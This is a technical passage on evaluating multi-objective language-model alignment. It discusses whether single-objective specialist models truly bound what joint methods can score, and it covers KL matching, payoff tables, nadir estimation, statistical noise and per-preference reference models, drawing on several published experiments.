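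Lee and colleagues work out this dilution for a single model that ignores the weights in its prompt. Averaged over training, reward $i$ counts with its mean weight $\mu_i$, so its influence on the optimal policy is $\mu_i/\beta$, compared with $1/\beta$ for a specialist. When the mean weights are equal, dividing $\beta$ by the number of objectives restores the influence to $1/\beta$. A coefficient of 0.2 becomes 0.1 for two objectives and 0.067 for three. MAESTRO's fronts improved with these lower coefficients, but the same runs also raised the training software's target for total KL divergence, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra drift. The correction is exact only for a model that ignores its weights, which training with weights in the prompt is meant to prevent.

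Evaluators can instead compare models at equal measured KL, which they can estimate from each model's own responses. Training each specialist at several values of $\beta$ then gives a curve of reward against KL. Suppose a helpfulness specialist scores 1.2 at 2 nats, 1.7 at 4 nats and 2.0 at 8 nats, and a multi-objective method scores 1.5 at 4 nats. The method is 0.5 below the highest specialist score but only 0.2 below the specialist at the same KL. Drawing the curve from saved checkpoints of a single run takes less compute, but an early checkpoint may not be the best policy at its KL.

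An evaluator who measures KL doesn't have to force it to be equal. Suppose specialist $\pi_i$ has truly maximized its reward minus the KL penalty. Any other policy $\pi$ in the same class then has a penalized score no higher than the specialist's, and rearranging that inequality gives

$$J_i(\pi) \le J_i(\pi_i) + \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

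where $\beta$ is the coefficient used to train the specialist. Take a specialist that scores 2.0 at 6 nats with $\beta = 0.1$. A method that drifts 4 nats can score at most 1.8 on that objective, while one that drifts 9 nats could reach 2.3. Reporting KL beside every score lets readers make this adjustment themselves.

### The payoff table

The next step is to score every specialist on every objective, including those it wasn't trained for. Researchers in classical optimization call the result a *payoff table*. Isermann and Steuer (1987), in *Computational experience concerning payoff tables and minimum criterion values*, describe building one by maximizing each objective separately and recording all of each solution's scores as a row. The best values lie on the diagonal, and together they form the *ideal point*.

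Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, report the scores needed for such a table. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF with a harmlessness reward and a helpfulness reward:

| Specialist | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | **1.91** | −1.23 |
| Harmlessness | −0.35 | **1.12** |

The original labels appear to be swapped, since the model labelled as the helpfulness specialist has the lower helpfulness score. The rows here follow the scores instead. The ideal point is (1.91, 1.12). The off-diagonal values show that training for helpfulness leaves harmlessness 2.35 below the harmlessness specialist's score, and training for harmlessness leaves helpfulness 2.26 below the helpfulness specialist's.

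Raw distances from the ideal point depend on each reward's units. A ratio removes them. The *share of the gain* that policy $\pi$ keeps on objective $i$ is

$$s_i(\pi) = \frac{J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J_i(\pi_i) - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The starting model scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the share. A negative share means the model got worse on that objective during training.

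The table by Tan and colleagues has no row for the starting model, so its scores don't give this ratio directly, but they do give a related one that sets zero at the other specialist's score. Tan and colleagues tested four methods at equal weights: their own method, PLC, along with GAPO, Rewards-in-Context and Rewarded Soups. PLC allows temporary losses on one objective when the others gain enough, while GAPO searches for updates that improve all objectives at once.

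| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of helpfulness range | Share of harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 101% | 60% |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 92% | 38% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 | −0.10 | 78% | 48% |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | −15% | 49% |

For PLC, the harmlessness figure is (0.18 + 1.23) / (1.12 + 1.23) = 60%. PLC scores 0.02 higher than the specialist on helpfulness, but this difference is tiny compared with the spread of scores between prompts.

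The choice of zero point can completely change how good a method looks. Suppose the starting model had scored 0.5 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness. PLC would then keep only 0.18 / 1.12 = 16% of the harmlessness gain, and GAPO's share would be −29%. The 60% figure includes credit for avoiding the damage that the helpfulness specialist did, while the 16% figure measures only improvement over the starting model. Most readers will take "keeps a share of the gain" to mean something closer to the second, but either is defensible if the evaluator states which one is reported. Tan and colleagues list the lack of a standard evaluation protocol as a limitation of the field, and reported percentages will not be comparable until there is one.

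The ratio is also unreliable when a specialist has hardly improved. If a clarity specialist moves from 0.80 to 0.81 and a multi-objective model reaches 0.83, the ratio is 300%. An evaluator should compare each specialist's gain with the variation between repeated training runs, and report raw scores when the gain is not clearly larger.

### When a specialist's score is an upper bound

Let $U_i$ be the highest average reward on objective $i$ that any policy in a given class can reach within a given KL budget. The specialist for objective $i$ and the multi-objective method both belong to that class, so neither can score above $U_i$. But the method can score above the specialist if the specialist's training fell short of $U_i$, and an evaluator can't verify whether it did for a language model. The specialist's score is therefore only guaranteed to be a lower bound on $U_i$, even when evaluators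 treat it as an upper bound.

Published work often blurs the distinction between an optimal policy and a trained model. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, define single-objective "optimal policies" as exact maximizers of reward minus a KL penalty, but then use off-the-shelf fine-tuned models as those policies. They also say their method approaches a "theoretical upper bound", which is actually the scores of models they trained on weighted sums of rewards. This matters little for building a combined model, as Li and colleagues do, because the component models only need to be good. It matters more when an evaluator measures other models against the same scores. If the single-objective models were downloaded, the evaluator may not even know how much data and tuning went into them or how far they drifted from their base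 model.

The specialist must also belong to the same class of models as the model it bounds. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, whose helpfulness specialist scored 1.04. That score doesn't bound larger models, and the 8-billion-parameter GAPO model scored 1.72. Methods that blend the next-token predictions of two models create a subtler mismatch. The blend can represent distributions that a single network of the same size may not, so even a perfectly trained single network wouldn't strictly bound it. The bound also applies only to the reward and prompts used.

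With little extra work, the evaluator can make the specialists' scores more credible as upper bounds. They can repeat each specialist run with different random seeds, train one specialist for twice as long to see whether its score still rises, and publish the specialists' KL divergence. These steps don't prove that a specialist is optimal, but if its score is still rising, it isn't. A specialist is also not optimal if any method within the same class and KL budget beats it on its own objective.

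### What the ideal point hides

Even perfect specialists would leave the middle of the frontier unknown. Suppose two specialists score (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the ideal point is (1, 1). The payoff table is the same whether the frontier is a straight line between them or bulges out to (0.9, 0.9). But a method that scores (0.5, 0.5) is optimal in the first case and falls 0.4 short of what is achievable on each objective in the second.

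Let $z_i$ be the ideal value on objective $i$, and $F_i$ the value at the frontier point that suits the user's weights. The measured shortfall is then a sum of two terms:

$$z_i - J_i(\pi) = \underbrace{(z_i - F_i)}_{\text{conflict}} + \underbrace{(F_i - J_i(\pi))}_{\text{failure of the method}}$$

The conflict term can be large. In the three-response example, the exact optimum at equal weights was 0.29 to 0.34 below the ideal point on each objective, depending on how the evaluator matched KL. PLC's harmlessness is 0.94 below the ideal value, and an evaluator can't tell from the specialists' scores how much of that gap a better method could close.

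The specialists do set a minimum standard, though. Choosing between the two at random for each prompt gives average scores on the straight line between theirs. Because KL divergence is convex, this mixture also drifts no further from the starting model than the specialists do on average. Any method that scores below the line therefore loses more than the conflict between objectives requires. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, choosing between the specialists with equal probability would average 0.78 on helpfulness and −0.06 on harmlessness. Rewarded Soups did worse on both, scoring −0.68 and −0.09. At least 1.46 of its 2.59 shortfall on helpfulness was avoidable.

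Rame and colleagues tested merging against the same line, and in their language tasks the merged models scored above it. The later experiment's poor result may therefore come from its particular setup or merge, and is weak evidence against merging in general. But an evaluator who saw only the distance to the ideal point might have attributed the whole loss to conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

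### Why the worst scores are harder to estimate

Evaluators often want the bottom of each objective's range as well as the top. The *nadir point* consists of the worst value each objective takes on the frontier. Zheng and Wang note in *Boundary Decomposition for Finding Nadir Objective Vector in Multi-Objective Discrete Optimization* that researchers widely use it with the ideal point to put objectives on a common scale. The range percentages above use this scaling, with the worst score in each column of the payoff table as the estimate of the nadir.

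With two objectives, the estimate is exact if both specialists lie on the frontier. If a frontier policy were less helpful than the harmlessness specialist, it couldn't be more harmless, because the specialist has the highest harmlessness. The specialist would then dominate the policy, so the policy couldn't be on the frontier. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves the result for two-objective problems in general.

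The condition can fail in alignment, because a harmlessness specialist gives helpfulness no weight and may learn to give bare refusals. Its helpfulness is then lower than at any point on the frontier, and the estimated range is too wide. *Nadir Values* (Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl, 2000) discusses a remedy from classical optimization, adding the other objectives with very small weights. An exact optimizer would then always return a point on the frontier. For a language model, weights such as 0.99 and 0.01 would at least encourage the specialist to avoid needless losses in helpfulness.

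With three objectives, the argument itself breaks down, because a policy can be worse than a specialist on two objectives and still be on the frontier thanks to the third. Suppose an evaluator has these scores:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Harmlessness specialist | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Humour specialist | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
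| Joking refusals | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Based on the three specialists, the estimated worst helpfulness on the frontier is 0.2. The fourth policy deflects every question with a joke and has a helpfulness of 0. No specialist or random mixture of specialists dominates it, because none reaches 0.8 on both harmlessness and humour. If these are the only policies available, the joking policy is on the frontier and the true worst helpfulness is 0. On the estimated scale, it would score −25% for helpfulness, as if it were outside the range of sensible trade-offs.

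Ehrgott and Tenfelde-Podehl give an example with a known exact answer. The task is to connect the points of a small network while keeping three kinds of cost low. Eight solutions are undominated, and the worst values of the three costs among them are 11, 8 and 7. The payoff table estimates these values as either (11, 7, 7) or (7, 7, 7), depending on which of two tied solutions the optimizer returns for the second cost. They add that the error of such estimates can be arbitrarily large.

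Isermann and Steuer measured how often this happens. They generated random linear problems, ten for each setting, and compared the payoff table's worst values with the true ones:

| Objectives | Ranges misjudged | Average part of a range missed | Largest part missed, average per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 74% | 16% | 35% |
| 7 | 83% | 12% | 33% |

They advised "extreme caution" with such estimates. Making sure that every row of the table is undominated doesn't solve the problem. In a four-objective example with 25 undominated corner solutions, that correction raised the number of solutions outside the estimated ranges from 6 to 12. Isermann and Steuer's percentages don't transfer to language models, because they could solve their problems exactly, whereas training the specialists adds further error.

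How much the error matters in practice depends on how the evaluator uses the estimate. In the problems above, only about 8% to 9% of the undominated corner solutions fell outside the estimated ranges. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) also argues that the extreme regions of a front are of little interest to someone choosing one good solution, unless some objectives matter more than others. That is reasonable for choosing a balanced model, but less so for evaluating a method meant to serve every preference, including extreme ones. With three or more objectives, the starting model is a safer zero point for normalized scores because an evaluator can measure it directly.

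### Why specialists are still worth training

Specialists need only one training run per objective, so five objectives take five runs rather than the 1,001 in a full grid of preference weights. An evaluation that includes Rewarded Soups needs these specialists anyway. The result is also easy to explain. If a model kept 90% of the helpfulness gain and 20% of the harmlessness gain, a product team can act on that without knowing anything about Pareto frontiers.

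The main argument for the practice is that a low score relative to the specialist is more reliable than a high one. Suppose the best possible helpfulness gain is 2.0, but an imperfect specialist gains only 1.6. A method that gains 1.2 appears to keep 75% when the true share is 60%, and one that gains 0.4 appears to keep 25% when the true share is 20%. As long as the method has gained something and the KL budgets match, a weak specialist can only make the method's share look larger than it is. A reported share of 25% therefore means that the model gets at most a quarter of the improvement available on that objective. Conflict between objectives may explain the loss, but a user who cares about that objective has still lost most of the benefit.

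## When a method scores above its supposed upper bound

A model trained on several objectives sometimes outscores a specialist on the specialist's own objective. Tan and colleagues report two such results for their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC). On helpfulness, PLC beat the specialist by 0.02 according to the reward model used in training. On harmlessness, it lost by 0.94 on the training reward but won by 0.57 when another language model graded the responses.

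They chose a version of Llama-3.1-8B without the safety training that chat models receive, fine-tuned it on HH-RLHF conversations, and then trained PLC and the specialists with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For testing, they kept every fourth prompt, sampled replies of up to 128 tokens and scored them with both reward models. DeepSeek-V3.2, acting as the judge, also graded replies to 500 of the test prompts from 0 to 10. The table shows means and standard deviations across test items, with equal weights for the multi-objective methods:

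| Model | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Helpfulness, judge | Harmlessness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 ± 1.30 | −1.23 ± 1.31 | 5.79 ± 1.95 | 8.47 ± 2.78 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.35 ± 1.85 | 1.12 ± 1.42 | 3.57 ± 2.25 | 8.71 ± 1.66 |
| PLC | 1.93 ± 1.90 | 0.18 ± 1.54 | 5.71 ± 1.98 | 9.28 ± 1.58 |
| GAPO | 1.72 ± 1.78 | −0.33 ± 1.47 | 5.18 ± 2.01 | 8.87 ± 2.06 |
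| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 ± 1.46 | −0.10 ± 1.38 | 4.41 ± 2.26 | 8.56 ± 2.29 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 ± 1.63 | −0.09 ± 1.38 | 4.03 ± 2.22 | 8.33 ± 2.42 |

The specialists are again named according to their scores, and the published sample replies support this reading. When asked how to quiet annoying children on a flight, the harmlessness specialist only reworded the question, which fits the row with low helpfulness.

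### Noise between prompts and between training runs

The judge's harmlessness grades, 8.71 ± 1.66 and 9.28 ± 1.58, seem to overlap so much that the difference could be chance. But a standard deviation across test items describes how much grades vary from one prompt to the next. The uncertainty of the average is the *standard error*, which shrinks as the number of prompts $n$ grows. For the gap between two averages with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

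$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.66^2 + 1.58^2}{500}} \approx 0.10$$

The gap of 0.57 is therefore 5.6 standard errors, with a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.77. The formula treats the two sets of grades as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. Even if one model had always done well exactly where the other did badly, the standard error would be 0.145, and the gap would still be almost four standard errors. An evaluator who has the individual grades should subtract them prompt by prompt and use the standard deviation of the differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error, because difficult prompts tend to lower both grades.

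The same calculation shows that PLC's lead of 0.02 on the helpfulness reward is within the noise. Lee and colleagues count about 8,500 test conversations in HH-RLHF, so keeping every fourth leaves at most about 2,100. With standard deviations of 1.90 and 1.30, the standard error of the gap is at least 0.05, more than twice the gap. It would take about 53,000 prompts for a gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors. The judge's helpfulness grades favour the specialist, 5.79 to 5.71, but that difference is also within the noise.

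Picking a method's best weight setting after seeing the results biases its score upward. If a method has eleven settings that all have the same true score as the specialist, with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will appear on average about 1.6 standard errors above its true score. Choosing the setting on separate validation prompts removes this bias.

Testing on more prompts says nothing about what would happen if the developers trained the models again. A new random seed changes the order of the data and the sampled responses, and the resulting model can have a different average. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of those averages between runs, and each model has $k$ runs, then

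$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap}) \approx \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{k}$$

Using more prompts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues measured the second, variation between seeds, over five seeds, using helpfulness and harmlessness reward models with the same names as those in the PLC experiment. At the weight setting where each method did worst, the standard deviation of the weighted reward was 0.018 for Bone Soups, 0.029 for MAESTRO and 0.078 for Rewards-in-Context. If two runs each have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so seed variation alone could produce a lead of 0.02.

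The judge's gap of 0.57 is harder to explain this way. With one run per model, the gap would shrink to two standard errors only if the average grades varied by about 0.19 between seeds. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap with a 1-billion-parameter model, where PLC scored 9.29 and the harmlessness specialist 8.63. This second result makes a lucky seed less likely, although several seeds at one model size would be better evidence.

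### A different scorer means a different objective

PLC's lead on the judge's harmlessness scale is probably real, but it doesn't refute the bound. Tan and colleagues trained the harmlessness specialist to maximize the reward model's score, and it still leads PLC on that score, 1.12 to 0.18. They did not train it to earn high grades from the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2. Their grading instructions give 9 or 10 only to replies that handle the safety boundary well, for example by offering a safe alternative, and 6 to 8 to replies that lecture the user or refuse a harmless request. The reward model may score such refusals much higher than the judge does, as Lee and colleagues found for the reward model of the same name.

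The harmlessness specialist is also a poor upper bound on the judge's scale. It scores 2.35 higher than the helpfulness specialist on the training reward for harmlessness, but the judge grades it only 0.24 higher, with a standard error of 0.14, so it may not be the more harmless of the two on the judge's scale.

An evaluator can detect this problem by scoring the same responses with both the training reward and the new judge. If the method beats the specialist only on the judge's grades, the specialist's bound on the training reward still holds. An empirical upper bound on the judge's grades would require a specialist trained on those grades, and its training would need the same checks as any other specialist's.

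### A win over every specialist

*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to specialist baselines. Its method, LambdaMix, adds one low-rank adapter per objective to a frozen model and mixes the adapters in proportion to the preference weights. For each training prompt, the mixed model generates a group of responses. LambdaMix standardizes each reward within the group, combines the rewards using the same preference weights, and updates the adapters towards responses that score above average.

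LambdaMix was compared with ten separately trained models, five from each of two related algorithms, GRPO and GDPO. Each algorithm's five models used weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the first objective, so the models at 0 and 1 served as single-objective baselines. On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix with equal weights scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, higher than all ten models on both. The GDPO model cited for comparison scored 5.040 and 7.747.

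Besides LambdaMix, two other multi-objective methods also exceeded at least one of the supposed upper bounds. An adaptation of Li and colleagues' hierarchical-experts method, which routes among trained adapters, had the highest helpfulness score of all the baselines, 5.439. A model that reads the weights in its prompt had the highest harmlessness score, 8.488. Weak specialists, extra drift from the starting model, or real help from the second objective are more plausible explanations than noise or a change of scorer. Noise is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, and training and evaluation both rely on reward models from the Beaver project.

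### A specialist with too little training or capacity

Karouzos and Aletras report that one LambdaMix run used fewer training responses than five GRPO specialist runs combined, so a single specialist could still have received less training than LambdaMix. LambdaMix also starts training at equal weights, the setting where it won, and widens the range of weights later.

Training every specialist for the same number of steps can put some at a disadvantage. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base separately on mathematics, code and instruction following, and the three runs levelled off after different numbers of steps. Stopping them all at the same step could therefore leave one specialist undertrained after another had stopped improving. These runs used example answers to imitate rather than rewards to maximize,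 but there is little reason to expect reinforcement learning runs on different rewards to level off closer together.

LambdaMix may also have more capacity than the specialists. An adapter of rank $r$ can change a weight matrix by at most rank $r$, while a mix of two such adapters can change it by up to rank $2r$. If each specialist used a single adapter of the same rank as LambdaMix's, LambdaMix could represent models that no specialist could, so the specialists' scores wouldn't be an upper bound on its scores. Retraining the specialists with adapters of rank $2r$ would remove this difference.

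Training the winning model further on helpfulness alone is often a better test for unfinished training than extending the specialist's own run. The evaluator keeps the original starting model as the reference for the KL penalty. If helpfulness rises well above 5.586 at the same KL divergence, both the old specialist and LambdaMix were below the ceiling. If it doesn't rise, the ceiling may be close, or the new run may be stuck.

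### Extra drift from the starting model

A method can also beat a perfectly trained specialist by moving further from the starting model. By the earlier inequality for KL-penalized specialists, a method in the same class can lead an optimal specialist by $g$ only if it has drifted at least $g/\beta$ nats further. For a lead of 0.5 at $\beta = 0.1$, that is 5 nats. If the measured difference in drift is only 2 nats, the specialist did not maximize its training objective. With a difference of 7 nats, the specialist may be optimal for its penalty, and the method may have gained its lead through the extra drift.

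Small leads require almost no extra drift. Tan and colleagues list an initial $\beta$ of 0.05, which their training software then adjusts to keep the KL near a target. At 0.05, a KL difference of 0.4 nats could account for PLC's lead of 0.02 on the helpfulness reward, and that lead may just be noise.

This calculation doesn't work for LambdaMix. It rescales the combined rewards in every batch, so $\beta$ is no longer the penalty per unit of KL in units of the original reward, and Karouzos and Aletras note that the updates need not maximize any fixed weighted sum. The evaluator has to compare LambdaMix with specialists at equal measured KL instead, and if LambdaMix's lead disappears there, drift explains the lead.

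### When one objective helps another

*Positive transfer* occurs when training on one objective improves performance on another. Researchers who train one network for several tasks have studied it for decades. In *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), Sener and Koltun compared image-recognition networks trained on single tasks with networks that shared most of their layers across tasks. They trained the shared networks with several methods, including weighting the tasks equally and their own method, which looks for updates that improve every task at once.

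| Measure | Single-task networks | Equal weights | Sener and Koltun's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, segmentation overlap (higher is better) | 60.68% | 54.59% | 66.63% |
| Street scenes, depth error (lower is better) | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.54 |
| 40 face attributes, average error (lower is better) | 8.77% | 9.62% | 8.25% |
| Two overlaid digits, accuracy on the left one | 97.23% | 96.46% | 97.26% |

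On street scenes, their method beat the single-task networks on all three tasks, the third of which was separating individual objects. On overlaid digits, where the two tasks seemed to compete for the network's capacity, it only matched them. Joint training with equal weights did worse than single-task training on every measure in the table. So whether joint training beats single-task training depends on both the objectives and how the training balances them.

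Sener and Koltun cite Stein's paradox as an early motivation for joint training. When a statistician estimates three or more averages from noisy data, estimating them together gives a lower expected total error than estimating each one separately, even if the quantities are unrelated, though individual estimates can get worse. This result makes positive transfer less surprising, but it doesn't imply that a joint model will beat every specialist.

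In language-model training, a second objective can raise the score on the first more directly. In another experiment by Karouzos and Aletras, models solve mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or word use. The accuracy score counts an answer only if it appears inside a complete answer block, so training on instruction-following could raise measured accuracy by teaching the model to format its answers properly, without improving its mathematics. A second reward can also give useful feedback on prompts where every sampled response gets the same score from the first.

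Training on a second objective can improve a model's score on the first by making good policies easier to find or by reducing overfitting to the training prompts. This positive transfer doesn't raise the ceiling on the first objective, which is already the best score that any policy in the class can reach within the KL budget. If a model beats the helpfulness specialist this way, the specialist fell short of the helpfulness ceiling, and more training might not fix that.

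If the joint model still leads across several seeds after evaluators match the models on training, tuning, capacity and KL divergence, transfer is the most likely explanation. A placebo run can test this further by shuffling the second reward's scores among the responses to each prompt, so that the scores keep the same spread but no longer reflect quality. If the joint model keeps its lead, the improvement did not come from the content of the second objective.

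### How often joint models beat specialists

LambdaMix's result is not typical of joint training or merging. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) trains a shared model with a separate output head for each objective. Combining the heads during generation recovers most of the gains from training on individual objectives. This is a good result for one model, but the specialists' scores remain the higher reference.

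Merging can do much worse. When Kim and colleagues merged a mathematics expert with a code expert, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50% as the code expert's share increased. No intermediate merge matched both experts. When each expert had trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two subjects, the merges did much better, scoring well on both subjects over a wide range of merging proportions. Training partly on the other objective evidently made the experts easier to combine, but that is a weaker result than beating a well-trained specialist.

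When a method is said to improve every objective, readers need to know what it was compared with. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu et al., 2025) trains a model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, and restricts later updates to directions that have little effect on what the model has already learned. In one Llama-3 experiment, the rate of harmless responses rose from 46.73% to 87.30%, and the other two scores also rose. These gains are relative to the starting model, and the main comparisons are with other multi-objective methods, so neither shows that OrthAlign beat a specialist trained on a single objective. The first training stage produces such a specialist for harmlessness, and comparing its harmlessness score with the final model's would show whether the later stages helped or hurt.

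### Replacing a beaten bound

If a method beats the supposed upper bound on the training reward, within the same model class and KL budget, and by more than the noise, its score becomes the new empirical upper bound. Every share of the gain calculated from the old bound then falls. For example, if the starting model in the LambdaMix experiment had a helpfulness score of 4.0, a method scoring 4.8 would achieve 77% of the GDPO model's gain but only 50% of LambdaMix's.

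A method that scores above a supposed upper bound shows that the bound was wrong, but not that the method has reached the frontier. Its score becomes the new bound, which is only the best score found so far. In the three-response example, suppose a specialist allowed to drift 0.296 nats stops training at a helpfulness of 0.70 instead of the optimal 0.863, and a multi-objective method with the same allowance scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.27 on harmlessness. The method beats the specialist on helpfulness, but a policy on the frontier scores 0.789 and 0.325, which is better on both objectives.

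## References for the middle of the frontier: one model per preference, and pooled results

Specialist models fix the ends of a frontier, but most users want something in between, and almost any curve could join the two ends. As a reference for the middle, some evaluators train a separate model for each set of preference weights. Others pool the results of every method they tested and keep the undominated ones.

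### One training run per set of weights

A per-preference model, or "oracle", can use all its capacity and training updates for a single set of preference weights, so it should be hard to beat at those weights.

The evaluator trains one such model at each point of a grid. With $M$ objectives and weights in steps of $1/k$, the number of runs is

$$\binom{k+M-1}{M-1}$$

At the 9.3 GPU hours that each run cost Lee and colleagues on average, a grid in steps of 0.1 costs:

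| Objectives | Runs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 |
| 3 | 66 | 612 |
| 4 | 286 | 2,650 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 9,280 |

Few evaluators train a separate model for every preference. For three objectives, Lee and colleagues use 13 sets of weights instead of 66, and the rivals they name in that setting are merged models and Rewards-in-Context, not per-preference models. On some tasks, Rame and colleagues trained only one such model, for equal weights, to save computation. That model is still a useful reference because equal weights are where a merged model is furthest from anything the developers trained directly.

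### When the oracle loses

Methods that need less training come close to per-preference models and sometimes beat them. In the summarization experiments of Rame and colleagues, the area between the front and an optimal point, where smaller is better, was 8% larger for merging than for per-preference training on news, and 1% smaller on Reddit posts. If the per-preference models were an exact oracle, merging could not have beaten them on Reddit posts. The 1% difference may just be noise, though, or it may reflect the number of points. Merging can add points without further training, while each extra per-preference point requires a training run, and more points fill in more of the same curve.

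MAESTRO's single model took slightly less training than the average per-preference run, yet Lee and colleagues report that its front matches or exceeds the front formed by all eleven per-preference models. They support this claim with plotted fronts, and their five-seed tables have no row for the per-preference models. The tables do include Bone Soups, a merging method. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's weighted reward averages 1.320 ± 0.040 over the grid, against 1.124 ± 0.021 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's lead over merging is therefore well supported, but its comparison with the per-preference models is much less so.

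If the lead over the oracle is real, a lack of compute doesn't explain it. Poor tuning might, since the learning-rate test that Lee and colleagues ran on MAESTRO and Bone Soups didn't include the per-preference models. The KL penalty also differs a little. MAESTRO is penalized for moving away from the starting model prompted with the same preference weights. If that prompt alone makes the starting model somewhat more harmless, MAESTRO isn't penalized for that part of the change, while a per-preference model is penalized for all of it. This advantage is probably small here, because prompting the starting model hardly changed its responses.

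Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to use the oracle even though it may fall short of the best possible trade-offs. They note that a single model's largest shortfall from the per-preference models is a lower bound on what it loses by serving every preference at once. Suppose the best possible weighted reward at some weights is 1.5, and the oracle and the single model both reach 1.3. The measured shortfall is 0, but the true one is 0.2. A large gap is therefore evidence of a large loss, while a gap of zero may only mean that both models fall equally short of the best possible reward.

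An evaluator can check the per-preference models against one another without further training by computing each model's penalized score (weighted reward minus the KL penalty) at every set of weights. If a model is exactly optimal for the weights it was trained on, no other model can score higher at those weights. Suppose the equal-weight model scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and the model trained with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness scores 1.1 and 0.4 at the same KL divergence. At equal weights, the second model's weighted reward is 0.75 and the first's is 0.70. Their KL penalties are the same, so the first model is at least 0.05 below the optimum for its own weights. The evaluator can then use the second model as the reference for both settings. Passing the check proves little, since all eleven models could be below their optima.

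### Trade-offs that no weighted sum selects

Perfect training would leave another gap. Suppose developers can build exactly five policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Wins when the weight on helpfulness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 to 0.25 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | never |
| D | 9 | 3 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 0.75 to 1 |

No policy dominates another, so all five are on the frontier. But C scores 5.5 at equal weights while B and D score 6, and at every other setting another policy also scores higher than C. Policies that score highest at some weights are *supported*. C is unsupported because the frontier has a dent there. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. The weights set the tilt of a straight line (a plane, for three objectives), and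 the best policy at those weights is the first achievable point the line touches as it slides in from outside. The line touches one of the other policies before it reaches C, whatever its tilt.

Of the usual eleven runs, three would return A, three E, two B and two D. The remaining run, at equal weights, would return either B or D. A finer grid of weights would return the same four policies more often. Das and Dennis showed in 1997 that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points even where the frontier has no dents.

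Choosing each weight based on earlier results saves runs. *SURF* (2026) describes Optimistic Linear Support as a standard method for this in multi-objective reinforcement learning. It starts with the extreme weights, then tries the weights at which the policies found so far tie, because a new policy could improve most there. In the example, runs at weights 0 and 1 find A and E, which tie at 0.5. A run at 0.5 might find B. B ties with E at about 0.56, and a run there finds D. Runs at the two remaining ties, 0.25 and 0.75, find nothing better. These six runs recover every supported policy and show that there are no others. This guarantee requires exact optimizers, which language-model training doesn't provide. Even with them, the method can't find C.

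Tchebycheff scalarization can. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal point, here (10, 10). With equal weights, C's larger shortfall is 5 before weighting, while B and D each have a shortfall of 7 on one objective, so C wins. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, restate the classical result that every frontier point wins this way at some weights. Optimizing it is slow, because the training signal jumps whenever a different objective becomes the worst. The number of steps needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ for convex problems, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth target. They therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. Written for rewards, with $z_i$ as the ideal value, it is

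$$\mu \log \sum_{i} \exp\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - J_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

where a smaller $\mu$ follows the true maximum more closely and a larger one gives a smoother function. Too much smoothing brings the blind spot back. In the five-policy example, $\mu = 1$ gives C a score of 2.97 and B 3.55, and lower is better, so C wins. At $\mu = 5$ the scores are 5.72 and 5.69, and B wins again. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a reinforcement-learning benchmark without language models, the smooth version was the most reliable choice on strongly dented frontiers. It needed a running estimate of the ideal point, however, and per-preference references built this way would inherit any error in that estimate.

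### Filling a dent by mixing models

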